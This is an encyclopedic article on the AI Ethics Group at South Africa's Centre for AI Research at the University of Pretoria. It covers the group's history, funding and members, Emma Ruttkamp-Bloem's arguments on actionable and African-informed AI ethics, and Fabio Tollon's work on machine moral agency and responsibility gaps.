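# The AI Ethics Group of South Africa's Centre for AI Research at the University of Pretoria

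## What the group is, who funds it and who belongs to it

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR) is a South African network of university research groups. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), the state research organisation, coordinates it. Most of the groups work on the technology itself, but the AI Ethics Group, in the Department of Philosophy at the University of Pretoria, studies how people ought to build and use AI and who should be held responsible for the harm it does. Its leader is Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher of science and technology who also led the experts who drafted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, according to a biography from HCSS, a Dutch security think tank.

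The group seems to be small, with one professor, a few associates whose main jobs are elsewhere, and a changing set of postgraduate students, some on CSIR scholarships. It is a group of philosophers in a network of computer scientists, which has to do with the way CAIR grew.

### From a joint centre to a national network

According to the University of Pretoria, Tommie Meyer and Deshen Moodley founded CAIR in November 2011 as a joint centre of the CSIR and the University of KwaZulu-Natal. Meyer headed the CSIR's group on knowledge representation and reasoning, a branch of AI in which researchers write facts and rules in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Moodley was a senior lecturer in computer science at KwaZulu-Natal. The CSIR named Meyer as director and Moodley as deputy director in its launch notice. The CSIR wanted the centre to do good theoretical and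 applied research, and to train more researchers through supervision, advanced courses and exchanges with other universities.

This first plan did not include ethics. The CSIR's list of groups and fields included knowledge representation, health information systems, computer vision and optimisation. Meyer's examples of what the centre might achieve were also technical. In one, software would recognise objects in video footage and pass the results to a reasoning program, which would help people manage an environmental disaster.

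The network proper dates from 2015, when CAIR took in four more universities (Cape Town, North-West, Pretoria and Stellenbosch) and the CSIR took on a coordinating role. Each member university now hosted one or more "nodes", which were research groups within its departments. The national Department of Science and Technology was CAIR's main funder and paid for it as part of a roadmap for research in information and communication technology. The roadmap's stated purposes were economic competitiveness and a better quality of life.

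Five universities became six by 2020, when the University of the Western Cape had joined. The foreword to SACAIR's *Proceedings of the First Southern African Conference for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020), a volume from CAIR's own conference, lists nine research groups:

| University | CAIR groups in November 2020 |
|---|---|
| Pretoria | Ethics of AI; AI for Development and Innovation; Mathematical and Computational Statistics |
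| Cape Town | Adaptive and Cognitive Systems Lab; Knowledge Representation and Reasoning |
| KwaZulu-Natal | Machine learning (deep learning) |
| North-West | Machine learning (deep learning) |
| Stellenbosch | Knowledge Abstraction and Representation |
| Western Cape | AI and Cybersecurity |

Pretoria thus had more groups than any other member. Both founders were by then at Cape Town.

CAIR continued to grow after that. *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*, an essay by Chiwewe and Marivate, lists eight universities, a figure they took from CAIR's website in 2024. In 2025 the science minister, Blade Nzimande, spoke of nine universities and 12 research centres, according to Paoli's *Nzimande wants coordinated AI adoption across higher education institutions*. The news site iAfrica also gives nine, including Sol Plaatje University. An undated speech by Nzimande, *Education World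 Forum Ministerial Exchange Session on Artificial Intelligence*, still gives five, although it mentions the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa, which opened only in 2022. The figure of five in recent documents probably comes from a sentence written in 2015.

CAIR also has an independent expert panel. In December 2020, its members included Rachel Adams, then a senior research specialist at the Human Sciences Research Council, another state research body.

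### The 2015 agreement and the money

The University of Pretoria's philosophers joined CAIR when it expanded. In 2015 the university and the CSIR signed a collaboration agreement specifically covering the Department of Philosophy and CAIR. In its outline of the agreement on the university's *Partnerships and Collaborations* page, the department says that Ruttkamp-Bloem's position at CAIR makes possible joint research and shared programmes for postdoctoral fellows, and brings scholarships for the department's postgraduate students who work on the ethics of AI. The outline omits the sums, the length of the agreement and the number of postdoctoral posts.

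Nine honours students, three master's students and three doctoral students have received CSIR funding through the agreement. (In South Africa, honours is a postgraduate degree, usually lasting one year, between the bachelor's and the master's.) The department's count is undated, so the pace is hard to judge. Fifteen students over ten years would be one or two a year, but if the department made the count in, say, 2019, the pace was about twice that. Most of the scholarships went to honours students, who may or may not have stayed in the field.

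The government quotes much larger sums in connection with CAIR, but they are not for CAIR alone. iAfrica reports that Nzimande, answering a parliamentary question, confirmed that South Africa had invested R484 million (very roughly US$27 million) over four years in AI, blockchain and related technologies. That money supports both CAIR and the Foundational Digital Capabilities Research platform, a ten-year programme that the science department and the CSIR launched in 2021. Chiwewe and Marivate list the six domains that the programme serves. One combines AI with robotics and cybernetics, and the others include cloud computing, the internet of things and quantum computing. iAfrica gives the platform's 2025/26 allocation as R98.5 million.

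Neither number is CAIR's budget, and the ethics group's own budget does not appear to be public. Dividing R484 million by the number of universities or research centres would not give a useful estimate, since a deep learning group has to pay for computing power and a philosophy group mostly has to pay for people. Ruttkamp-Bloem is on the philosophy department's permanent staff, so the university presumably pays her salary and the CSIR's contribution goes to students and postdoctoral fellows. If so, the student count is a better guide to the group's size than any of the sums in rand.

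### Three CAIR groups at Pretoria

Pretoria has three CAIR groups, so someone listed under "CAIR, University of Pretoria" does not necessarily belong to the ethics group. The statisticians set up their node, also in 2015, with Alta de Waal as its representative. It does applied data science research and trains people to do it, both in the Department of Statistics and across other departments. The third group, AI for Development and Innovation, must be the one in the Department of Informatics, which studies information systems and how organisations use them. Aurona Gerber, who edited the 2020 conference proceedings, belongs to both that department and CAIR.

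In 2020 the three groups planned to take a common name, FATES-AI, which stands for Fair, Accountable, Transparent, Ethical and Sustainable AI. The University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020), a news item of 24 April, announced that they had won the bid to host that year's national AI conference and would use it to launch their collaboration under that name. The first three words were already often grouped together in machine learning research. "Ethical" and "sustainable" widened the name to include the philosophers and the interest in African development that all three groups could partly claim.

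The pandemic then delayed the conference from December 2020 to February 2021, and the name seems to have fallen out of use. It is missing from SACAIR's call for papers for the postponed meeting and from Ruttkamp-Bloem's November 2020 foreword to the proceedings, which describes each Pretoria group separately. There is no sign of it after 2020. The groups still cooperated on the conference, with Ruttkamp-Bloem as general chair, Gerber as technical chair and de Waal as one of the chairs for machine learning theory.

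### The leader and the research aims

Ruttkamp-Bloem came to the ethics of AI from logic. According to the International Academy for the Philosophy of Science, of which she is a member, her doctorate lay between mathematical logic and the philosophy of science. In her thesis she used model theory to develop a realist analysis of the structure of scientific theories. Model theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how sentences in a formal language relate to the structures in which they are true. Realists hold that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can observe. She has continued to work on these questions. She has represented South Africa in the international union for the history and philosophy of science since 2014, and she is an associate editor of the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*.

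She also still supervises in formal logic. Her entry in the University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy Areas of Supervisory Expertise* includes preferential logic, which deals with conclusions that normally follow but that a reasoner may have to withdraw on learning more. For example, a reasoner may conclude that a bird can fly, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. Meyer works on the same kind of reasoning and co-wrote three papers on it in the 2020 proceedings. This shared interest may help explain why a philosopher of science joined CAIR, though that is a guess.

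As the group's leader, she set out her own research aims in the news item of April 2020. The first was fairness and transparency in data ethics, including whether a system trained on past records treats some people worse than others and whether those people can find out why it decided as it did. The second was machine ethics, where she was interested in "artificial" morality, the idea that a machine could reason or act morally. She also listed the effect of social robots, which people deal with as carers or companions, on human societies and human contact. Her other topics were AI and children, trustworthy AI, and AI and sustainability in Africa. Her broader aim was to ensure that "a voice from Africa is heard" wherever people discuss the values that guide science and technology.

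A separate strand of research is in the philosophy of science. Philosophers have long distinguished how scientists arrive at a hypothesis from how they justify it, and Ruttkamp-Bloem asks where machine learning fits, since it can find patterns that no theory predicted.

The list has changed slightly since then. Her profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, dates from after her appointment to the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body in 2023. It adds the ethics of autonomous weapons and no longer includes children. The International Academy's biography puts more weight on policy and describes her as wanting rules for AI that respect cultural differences and still amount to global regulation. These descriptions are of her own work rather than a programme that everyone in the group follows, although the students' theses stay close to them.

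### Associates and students

Ruttkamp-Bloem has led the group since at least 2020. Beyond her, only a few names have a documented link to it.

Samuel Segun has kept his connection to the ethics group while working elsewhere. Science Forum South Africa's *African Histories and Philosophies of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the programme of a conference session that December, lists him as a research associate of the group. He had just completed a doctorate at the University of Johannesburg, where he tried to build an ethical theory for autonomous systems on African values. He is now a senior researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, which describes him as a research fellow of the CAIR group in a profile recent enough to include a 2025 publication. He and Ruttkamp-Bloem were also among the editors of a 2022 book, *Selected Issues in the Ethics of AI*, so his affiliation has involved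 some joint work.

Fabio Tollon's link to the group is slightly less direct. Stellenbosch University's *People* page for its Unit for the Ethics of Technology lists him as a research associate of CAIR at the University of Pretoria but doesn't name a group. He writes on moral responsibility, free will and the ethics of AI, and of CAIR's three groups at Pretoria, only the ethics group fits that work. The page, which is undated, lists his main post as a postdoctoral position at the University of Edinburgh, and he also holds a fellowship at Stellenbosch.

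Two doctoral students can be linked to Ruttkamp-Bloem by name. One of them, Bongani Andy Mabaso, completed his thesis on ethics for everyday robots, *Robots are not ethical like people*, in August 2020. She supervised it, and the external co-supervisor was Deshen Moodley, who had founded CAIR with Meyer nine years earlier. One would hope that placing philosophers in such a network would lead to philosophy theses co-supervised by computer scientists, and Mabaso's is the only documented example.

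Karabo Samuel Maiyane followed in 2024 with *Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective*, on care robots and autonomous weapons. The library record lists Ruttkamp-Bloem, presumably as supervisor. Maiyane had been involved with the group since at least 2020, when he was a student organiser of that year's conference. The university does not name the fifteen scholarship holders, so it is unclear whether he or Mabaso was one of them.

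The University of Pretoria's *Theses and Dissertations (Philosophy)* catalogue lists other theses from the department in the same area, including a 2019 defence of artificial moral reasoning in autonomous weapons, a 2020 dissertation on sex robots and a 2023 case study of how the broadcaster MultiChoice handles conflicts between ethical principles for AI. Their subjects closely match the group's aims, but the catalogue listing doesn't name the supervisors. At least two of Ruttkamp-Bloem's colleagues in the department also supervise work on the ethics of technology or AI, so she may have supervised only some of these students.

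## Making AI ethics effective and open to African knowledge

Ruttkamp-Bloem's papers on AI ethics start from the view that her field has produced lists of principles when it needed people with the habit of acting on them, and that it has drawn up those lists largely without Africans. More than 80 guides to AI ethics were public by mid-2019, according to Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) in *Operationalising AI ethics*, yet 2020 brought repeated news stories about ethically questionable uses of AI. They attribute this partly to theory that is too abstract to help the people who design the systems. Ruttkamp-Bloem agrees that the guidelines have done little.

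### Habits instead of lists

In *The quest for actionable AI ethics* (2020), Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that guidelines seem, on the whole, to have no significant effect on how people build and use AI, and that trustworthy AI will remain an ideal unless this changes. AI ethics therefore has to become actionable, meaning that it has to change what developers, firms and governments do. She thinks this requires researchers from several disciplines to work on concrete problems, and AI ethics to become a "dynamic system" based on virtue ethics.

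Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, is concerned with the character a person should have, while other theories focus on rules or outcomes. If a bank's guidelines require developers to test a lending model for bias before release, a developer who merely follows the rule will run the test and file the result. One with a habit of fairness will also consider whether the test data included people who have never had a bank account, and will check again once the model is in use. This example is not hers, but it illustrates the role virtue can play in her argument. No list of principles covers every case, so someone has to notice the cases it misses and feel responsible for them. She wants this of every "AI actor", a term from the drafting of the UNESCO Recommendation that covers researchers, programmers, companies, public bodies and end users. Each should take responsibility for their own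 actions and hold the others accountable for theirs.

She defended the "dynamic" part more fully in a 2023 chapter on AI ethics in Africa. AI changes so fast that regulation always seems to lag behind. Ethicists work closer to events than lawmakers do, so they can warn of harms early and point out where people need legal protection.

This gives a country what she calls "AI ethics capital", a term she coined. She defines it as the up-to-date, multi-disciplinary knowledge and skills of individual AI actors, which drive their ethical habits and inform the country's guidelines. In the 2023 chapter she discusses it alongside two similar notions, UNESCO's "AI readiness" and Aco Momčilović's "national AI capital", a country's capacity to develop AI and cope with its challenges. All three rise and fall, so she wants regulation that can scale with them. A rule that hospitals must hire an independent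 auditor for their diagnostic software, say, does little in a country that has no such auditors. Her definition locates the capital in people's skills and habits, as a virtue ethicist would. But it gives no unit or scale, so a government could not use it to tell whether its capital had grown since last year.

The vocabulary of policy debates may also be part of the problem. In *Re-imagining Current AI Ethics Policy Debates* (2022), Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that policy-makers still talk about AI in Cartesian terms, roughly as if human minds were self-contained and separate from mere objects, including machines. She counters with Andy Clark's proposal that tools can be part of a person's mind, as a notebook might be for someone who relies on it for every address. She also draws on Peter-Paul Verbeek and Olya Kudina, who study how technologies shape people's values in use, including how Google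 Glass, spectacles with a camera, affected the value of privacy.

From these she develops the notions of "extended moral agency" and "moral affordance". In psychology, an affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a creature, as a chair allows sitting. A moral affordance is presumably an opportunity that a technology gives people to act well or badly. If she is right, a guideline that fixes the meaning of privacy before a product exists will go out of date as people use the product, which is another reason for ethics to be dynamic. The idea also complicates her 2020 argument, because holding each actor responsible for their own actions is harder once agency extends across people and their devices.

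Many critics think the main weakness of AI ethics is that nobody can enforce it. Thilo Hagendorff, himself an AI ethicist, called principles "essentially weak" for this reason. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* cites him alongside complaints of "ethics-washing", in which a company uses the language of principles to cover up wrongdoing. Virtue is, if anything, harder to enforce than a principle. The developer at the bank may notice the missing applicants and still be overruled by a manager who has a launch date to meet.

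The objection is especially strong in South Africa now. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft national AI policy in April 2026, according to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026). The article also describes a doctoral thesis in law by Nokuthula Olorunju, who wants the country to abandon its "wait-and-see" approach and adopt a binding framework based on the constitution.

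*Ethics and governance in the digital age* (Mišić 2021) defends AI ethics, arguing that it need not be toothless and that governing technology takes moral evaluation as well as law. The force of the criticism also depends on which kind of ethics the critics mean. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti 2025) separates ethics *and* AI, ethics *in* AI and ethics *of* AI, each with its own research questions and expertise. A philosopher who works out what fairness requires has not failed because a company ignored the answer. But Ruttkamp-Bloem can't use that distinction as a defence, since she made effect on practice the test. Her better defence is that ethics comes before law and helps lawmakers decide where to look. This still concedes a good deal to the critics, because ethicists can identify harm and argue for a remedy, but holding others accountable, the second half of what she asks of AI actors,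 usually takes a regulator, a court or at least an employer who listens.

### Who counts as a knower

In the 2023 chapter, she also argues that AI ethics has wronged Africans. She relies on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who used the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In hermeneutical injustice, members of a group lack the concepts they need to understand their experience or explain it to others, as women did before "sexual harassment" had a name.

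Ruttkamp-Bloem holds that the exclusion of Africans from global debates on AI ethics involves both. Other work supports the premise that Africans are largely absent. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, notes that recent comprehensive surveys of AI ethics initiatives found none from African actors. A study led by Abdullah Hasan Safir, summarised in Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025), concludes that the field marginalises people in the global South.

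Yilma disagrees with her about the type of injustice. He thinks that shutting out African academics is testimonial injustice, because they are excluded for their identity. That seems too narrow, because academics who are never invited have given no testimony to discount. Their absence also deprives the debate of concepts they would have brought, which is closer to hermeneutical injustice.

Ruttkamp-Bloem also suspects that the exclusion reinforces itself. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, distinguishes representational harm, in which a system reinforces the subordination of a group, from allocation harm, in which it denies a group some opportunity or resource. Ruttkamp-Bloem hypothesises that representational harm and testimonial injustice make each other worse, and that allocation harm and hermeneutical injustice do the same. She says social analysis "may very well" confirm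 this. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) mentions an incident consistent with her hypothesis, in which a generative AI produced images of baboons in response to African names but not English ones. The person who noticed was African. Without Africans among the testers, such images are more likely to reach the public, and the prejudice they spread gives people another reason to discount what Africans say.

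The injustice can also arise within a system. According to *Equity Bias* (2026), a system that lacks the concepts to interpret marginalised people's experiences can produce false positives and false negatives that affect their health.

She also claims that rules made without Africans work less well. She argues that people fully adopt a technology only where they trust it, and that they more readily follow rules whose terms they recognise. Rules written in unfamiliar terms would therefore protect people less, and the country would miss some of the benefits of AI. She warns that weak regulation exposes African states to "ethics dumping", in which transnational companies move core operations to wherever the rules are laxest, so she does not conclude that these states should wait for perfect rules.

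### Imported principles and a Namibian identity system

Egypt's 2023 Charter for Responsible AI contains five principles: human-centredness, accountability, fairness, transparency and explainability, and safety and security. Yilma finds nothing distinctively Egyptian or African in them. They closely follow the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the charter highlights that Egypt was the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD principles.

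Officials in Namibia could apply the same five principles to a national digital identity system, together with the usual rule that each adult consents to the use of their own data. They could publish what the system does with the data, appoint someone to answer for errors, test for bias and secure the database. These measures would be worthwhile, since a leak of personal records would harm people in Namibia much as it would in Norway.

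One person's record may still reveal facts about relatives who did not consent. Amugongo and colleagues point out that research ethics protocols in southern Africa require a community's consent before an individual's. The five principles include no such step. People may also judge the system by its loyalty to them, which is not on the list of principles. The designers of Namibia's actual digital identity system took account of a finding that people's trust in an organisation's use of their data reflects the organisation's loyalty to them. A form about individual consent would give a villager no place to complain that the ministry had betrayed the village.

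That last difficulty is close to hermeneutical injustice, even if nobody intended it. A charge of testimonial injustice needs more evidence, such as evidence that Namibians raised the point and the drafters dismissed it because of who was speaking. The charge is weaker still for Egypt, whose government chose the principles and says so publicly. But that choice may not have been entirely free, since Amugongo and colleagues observe that using the international vocabulary brings African practitioners legitimacy and money.

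The evidence that the imported rules would work worse is only suggestive. Amugongo and colleagues surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries and found that they trusted AI less when it involved data about people. But 90% of them had degrees and most had links to workshops on trust in AI, so their views may not reflect the villager's. Comparing enrolment or complaints under imported and local rules would be a better test. A more basic worry is that the list of principles is incomplete. Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank, argues in *Beyond fairness* (2026) that frameworks from elsewhere may address certain technical risks but still miss questions of development, access and power. For example, an identity system can meet all five principles while a foreign supplier owns it.

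### Personhood, duties and ubuntu

The African philosophy in Ruttkamp-Bloem's 2023 chapter is mainly about what a person is. She draws most on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who held that people are social by nature and that belonging to a community is not optional. His communitarianism is moderate because he gives the individual and the community equal moral status. Individual rights come with responsibilities to others, and nobody may use those rights in ways that damage shared values such as peace and solidarity. For Gyekye, the common good consists of things that everyone needs, such as dignity and respect, rather than the sum of what each person wants.

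She compares this with the views of Motsamai Molefe, who puts duties to others before rights, and Claude Ake, who denied that African thought has individual rights. She doesn't follow Ake, and insists that she is not questioning whether Africans have or respect human rights. She takes the debate as a warning about wording, because a policy that opens with individual entitlements may sound foreign to people who begin with what they owe one another, even when both approaches would protect the same things.

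She discusses ubuntu through the example of Masakhane, a grassroots group that researches language technology for African languages. Its principles include the isiZulu saying that a person is a person through other people. She finds that some of Masakhane's principles overlap with those on Western lists, as ubuntu does with solidarity, while others, such as putting Africa at the centre, are particular to the group but easy for outsiders to understand. She ends with the hope that ubuntu could tie together a global ethics of AI, but she does not derive rules for designers from it.

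Yilma nevertheless counts her among the scholars who present ubuntu as a viable complement to Western AI ethics, but he thinks ubuntu is too unclear to serve as one. People have used the word for a worldview, a philosophy, a political ideal and even a way of doing business. The saying about persons became its popular definition only in the early 1990s. He grants that engineers know how to build values into technology, but argues that they need values with definite content, and that it is far from obvious how a developer would make a product more "socially constituted".

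This is a strong objection to using ubuntu as a design specification. But "fairness" was also vague until people argued over what it meant for a lending model, and similar work on relational ethics has begun. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) recasts privacy as "relational integrity", on the grounds that data about one person affects others, so one person's permission is not enough to make its use ethical. A designer could apply this by, for instance, asking who else a record describes. *African Data Ethics* (2025) goes further, with a framework for data science that it tries out on two African projects. Ruttkamp-Bloem's own use of ubuntu needs less precision, because she is mostly concerned with how people negotiate and phrase a policy. Her closing hope for a global ethics is more open to criticism.

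Yilma also asks whose ethics count as "African". The African Union has 55 member states, and philosophers who write about African ethics often leave out the north of the continent. He read the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and only Benin's contained values close to ubuntu, though it didn't use the word. South Africa led the work on a continental AI blueprint in 2021, but he found no trace of ubuntu in it. In the survey by Amugongo and colleagues, leanings towards individualism also varied with the country in which people grew up.

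Ruttkamp-Bloem admits that it is risky to speak of the continent as a homogeneous whole, but does so to make general observations. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024), by the group's research associate Segun, gives her some support by identifying two values that nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics in the literature prize. That leaves out Egypt, and the literature is not the same as what people believe. On the other hand, the absence of ubuntu from the national strategies is awkward for Yilma. Mauritius's drafters used the policies of mainly OECD countries as their benchmark, which is what one would expect if Western terms dominate the debate, as Ruttkamp-Bloem says they do. She and Yilma are closer than they look, since Yilma also wants a plural African AI ethics and calls on people in Africa to define it.

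Other African critics want more than a say in the wording. In Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026), a group of fellows complains that AI companies almost certainly never properly paid or credited the communities whose knowledge went into their systems. In *From epistemic injustice to epistemic justice*, Mdhlane and Masisi argue that ethical frameworks themselves reproduce the injustice, and they call for "epistemic sovereignty". Both work at the University of Pretoria, though nothing connects them with the ethics group.

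Ruttkamp-Bloem has moved somewhat closer to these concerns. In May 2025 she gave a talk on whether responsible AI is for or against social justice. UC Riverside (2025) announced that the talk would draw partly on her new chapter about relationality and data justice in Africa. Her themes were algorithmic colonialism and intergenerational justice, or what people today owe to those who will live with the systems they build.

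### Human rights law, AI safety and human-level AI

Her emphasis on culture raises the question of what happens when a community's values conflict with someone's rights. Suppose the elders of a village consent to a data project and some of the women object. Ruttkamp-Bloem allows different interpretations of a value only within the limits of international law, so the women's rights should prevail. *Situated ethics* (Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that communities should help to design AI policy, with universal human rights as a defence against abuse in the name of culture. But international human rights law is largely a law of individual rights, so African ideas can change how people understand and phrase the rules more easily than they can change the minimum that the rules must guarantee.

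In *Reflections on AI*, an April 2024 interview with the AI ethics institute of the Technical University of Munich (TUM IEAI), she called international law the "bottom line" for governing AI and said that in some cases ethics cannot do what human rights law can. In her view, ethics gives the first warning of a violation and helps people think about where their norms come from. She divides ethics into a "what", the principles; a "how", the technical tests for bias or transparency; and a "why", which for her is human agency. She said that governments and other AI actors have a positive duty to ensure that AI does not threaten anyone's ability to attain a life of well-being. She also returned to privacy, which collectivist and individualist traditions both respect but interpret differently.

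Ruttkamp-Bloem has developed her view of AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, less fully in print. In *What gives the Ethics of AI its Bad Name?*, the abstract of an undated talk, she proposes to both distinguish ethics from safety and connect them, but does not say where the line should run. Some other South Africans are more suspicious of safety. The University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026) describes "safety" as an anxiety of designers and owners, and argues that in Africa such debates cannot be separated from a history of extraction.

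In the Munich interview she also said the biggest misconception about AI was that it had reached human level or was very close. She thought this belief "exceptionally dangerous" because it made companies and universities feel compelled to adopt the technology. Her doubt about how near human-level AI was reflects the state of the technology in April 2024. By late 2026 AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Her example is less dated because it depends less on what the models can do. She had heard many people say that generative AI would transform African education for the good, and replied that children in rural areas might have no access to it, or might have to use it without a teacher to tell them when an answer was wrong.

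## Whether machines can be moral agents, and who answers for the harm they do

Ruttkamp-Bloem wants every AI actor to take responsibility for what they do. Machine ethics, the group's second line of work, covers whether a machine could itself be responsible. PhilPeople lists "the artificial moral agent project" among her research fields, but the most detailed arguments come from Fabio Tollon, the CAIR research associate who has worked mainly in Edinburgh since 2023.

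Tollon's papers address three questions. The first is whether a machine can be a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it. The second is whether it can be a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. (A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.) The third is who is responsible when a machine causes harm. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when nobody, it seems, can fairly be held responsible.

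A refused loan raises all three. Suppose a South African lender buys a model whose developers trained it on borrowers in another country. A trader who has paid into a savings club every month for ten years applies for a loan. She has never had a credit card, and people without one often defaulted in the foreign data, so the model gives her a low score. The lender follows the scores and refuses her a loan she would have repaid.

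Tollon developed his boldest claims about machines before his association with CAIR, which his CV dates to 2021. His main paper on moral agents, *Do others mind?*, came out that year, but its argument comes from his Stellenbosch thesis, *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019). His paper on moral patients, *The artificial view* (2020), lists only Stellenbosch, where he took his master's degree, as an affiliation. Two later papers on responsibility, *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) and *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024, with Ann-Katrien Oimann), list Pretoria among their affiliations.

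### Moral agency without a mind

In the thesis, Tollon argues against Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology. Johnson holds that in a moral action, the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause an outward event that affects a moral patient. She thinks computers have no such mental states and so cannot be moral agents.

Tollon replies that people cannot observe each other's mental states and can only infer them from behaviour. If moral agency required mental states that others could verify, nobody could show that anyone was a moral agent. But an acceptable theory has to count ordinary adults as moral agents. He concludes that mental states cannot be a requirement, and that people should identify moral agents by what they do.

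His replacement comes from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside intervention, and can revise the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. A rock meets none of these conditions, while an email filter that learns its user's preferences is at least an agent. Floridi and Sanders call the ability to change state without outside intervention "autonomy", but Tollon prefers "independence from human control" because "autonomy" brings in old disputes about free will.

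The lender's model would count as a moral agent if it kept updating itself as borrowers repaid or defaulted, but it would not be an agent at all if its developers fixed its rules before selling it. That is an odd moral distinction, since the trader gets the same refusal either way.

The argument from other minds is also weaker than it looks, because Johnson requires agents to have mental states but does not require anyone to prove that they have them. Similarly, a patient either has a disease or doesn't, whether or not a doctor can tell. People also have better grounds for inferring a mind in a neighbour, whose brain and history are much like their own, than in a scoring program. Tollon can answer that in practice people have only outward evidence when they decide who is a moral agent. That may be true, but it explains how to recognise a moral agent rather than what makes something one.

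Jen Semler reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. According to MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, a notice of her journal article, she identifies four capacities at the core of moral agency: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that a being could have all four without consciousness. Her conditions are much harder to meet than those of Floridi and Sanders. The lender's model, which turns an application into a score, would not meet them because it has no concept of fairness.

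Even if the model were a moral agent, it might not deserve blame. Floridi and Sanders think it would be ridiculous to blame a machine. They compare the machine to a child whose parents know that she did wrong but don't hold her fully responsible. Tollon calls such a position "conservative" and contrasts it with the "progressive" view that a machine can be responsible in the same way as a person.

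He illustrates the difference with a case from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a bank's algorithm rejects black mortgage applicants even though its designers hid the applicants' race from it. On the conservative view, only people, such as the programmers and the bank's executives, can be to blame. On the progressive view, an inquiry might clear the developers and find the algorithm responsible, provided it could have behaved otherwise. The same reasoning would apply to the trader's refusal.

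Tollon supports the progressive view with the example of psychopaths. Courts imprison psychopaths who may be unable to appreciate that they did wrong, and this protects other people. He argues from this that an agent can be responsible without caring about blame, and that people could "punish" a machine by reprogramming it or turning it off. He admits that philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are responsible.

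But protecting people from something is different from blaming it. A manufacturer recalls a car with bad brakes without holding the car responsible, and turning off the lender's model looks much more like a recall than a punishment. Tollon also suggests that the progressive view could help compensate victims, but a model has no money, so a person or company would still have to pay the trader.

### Whether a machine can be wronged

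The lender wrongs the model by turning it off only if the model is a moral patient. In *The artificial view*, Tollon criticises what Steve Torrance calls the Organic View. On this view, only beings that can feel can be moral patients, and only moral patients can be moral agents. Torrance is sympathetic to the view but doesn't quite endorse it. He reasons that moral decisions require "empathic rationality", the ability to identify with what others experience. A machine that feels nothing would lack this ability, however well it reasoned.

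The first of Tollon's two objections is that people tend to judge whether a creature can feel by how much it resembles them. Fish use tools and cooperate, and their perception and cognition often match or exceed those of other vertebrates. Yet people rarely show fish much moral concern, partly because they cannot hear them or read their faces. A similar bias could make people overlook a machine that deserved concern.

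His other objection is that nobody can check whether something is sentient, meaning able to feel. He contrasts this with the British game show *Would I Lie to You?*, in which players guess whether an opponent's story is true and the opponent eventually reveals the answer. A brain scanner would not settle the question of sentience, because a description of blood flow in a brain does not describe what an experience is like.

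His own tentative suggestion is to treat behaviour as evidence, together with a being's internal make-up and its relations with people, and to err on the side of moral concern. To interpret behaviour, he borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires.

The fish example partly counts against Tollon's argument. People were wrong about fish, and scientists corrected them by studying fish more closely, which suggests that researchers can investigate sentience, if imperfectly. That is a reason to look for better tests of sentience rather than give up on it. Tollon partly accepts this, since he calls behaviour a helpful guide to whether a being is sentient. The lender's model shows no sign of pain or preference, so he and Torrance could both turn it off with a clear conscience.

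They could still disagree about a more sophisticated machine. In *The artificial view*, Tollon assumes for the sake of argument that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Anyone who called a machine a moral agent would then owe it something and could not simply reprogram it. In the thesis he rejects this assumption, so he can hold a machine responsible without giving it any rights.

### Who answers for the refused loan

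By 2022 Tollon was more concerned with how people react to the machines they already have. In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon starts from P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that responsibility rests on "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, with which people respond to the good or ill will of others. People suspend these attitudes when someone has an excuse, like a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. They also suspend them for beings that cannot be fully responsible, such as small children. Tollon puts AI systems with the small children, and he tests this against three kinds of responsibility that the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes:

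- **Attributability** is about character. People admire or disdain others for what they care about, and current AI systems do not care about anything.
- **Answerability** is about judgement. The lender's model can at best supply an explanation, such as that applicants without credit cards score lower. Whether that is a good reason to refuse this trader is a matter of justification, and only a person can justify the decision.
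- **Accountability** is about regard for others. The model cannot weigh the trader's interests, so it cannot treat them with contempt, and her anger at it would be as misplaced as anger at a phone that crashed.

He also considers Daniel Tigard's proposal that machines should give simple answers when users ask for them. For example, a machine might tell the trader that she had "no credit history". Tollon thinks such answers could satisfy people, but he warns that companies might use them to gloss over ethical problems in their designs.

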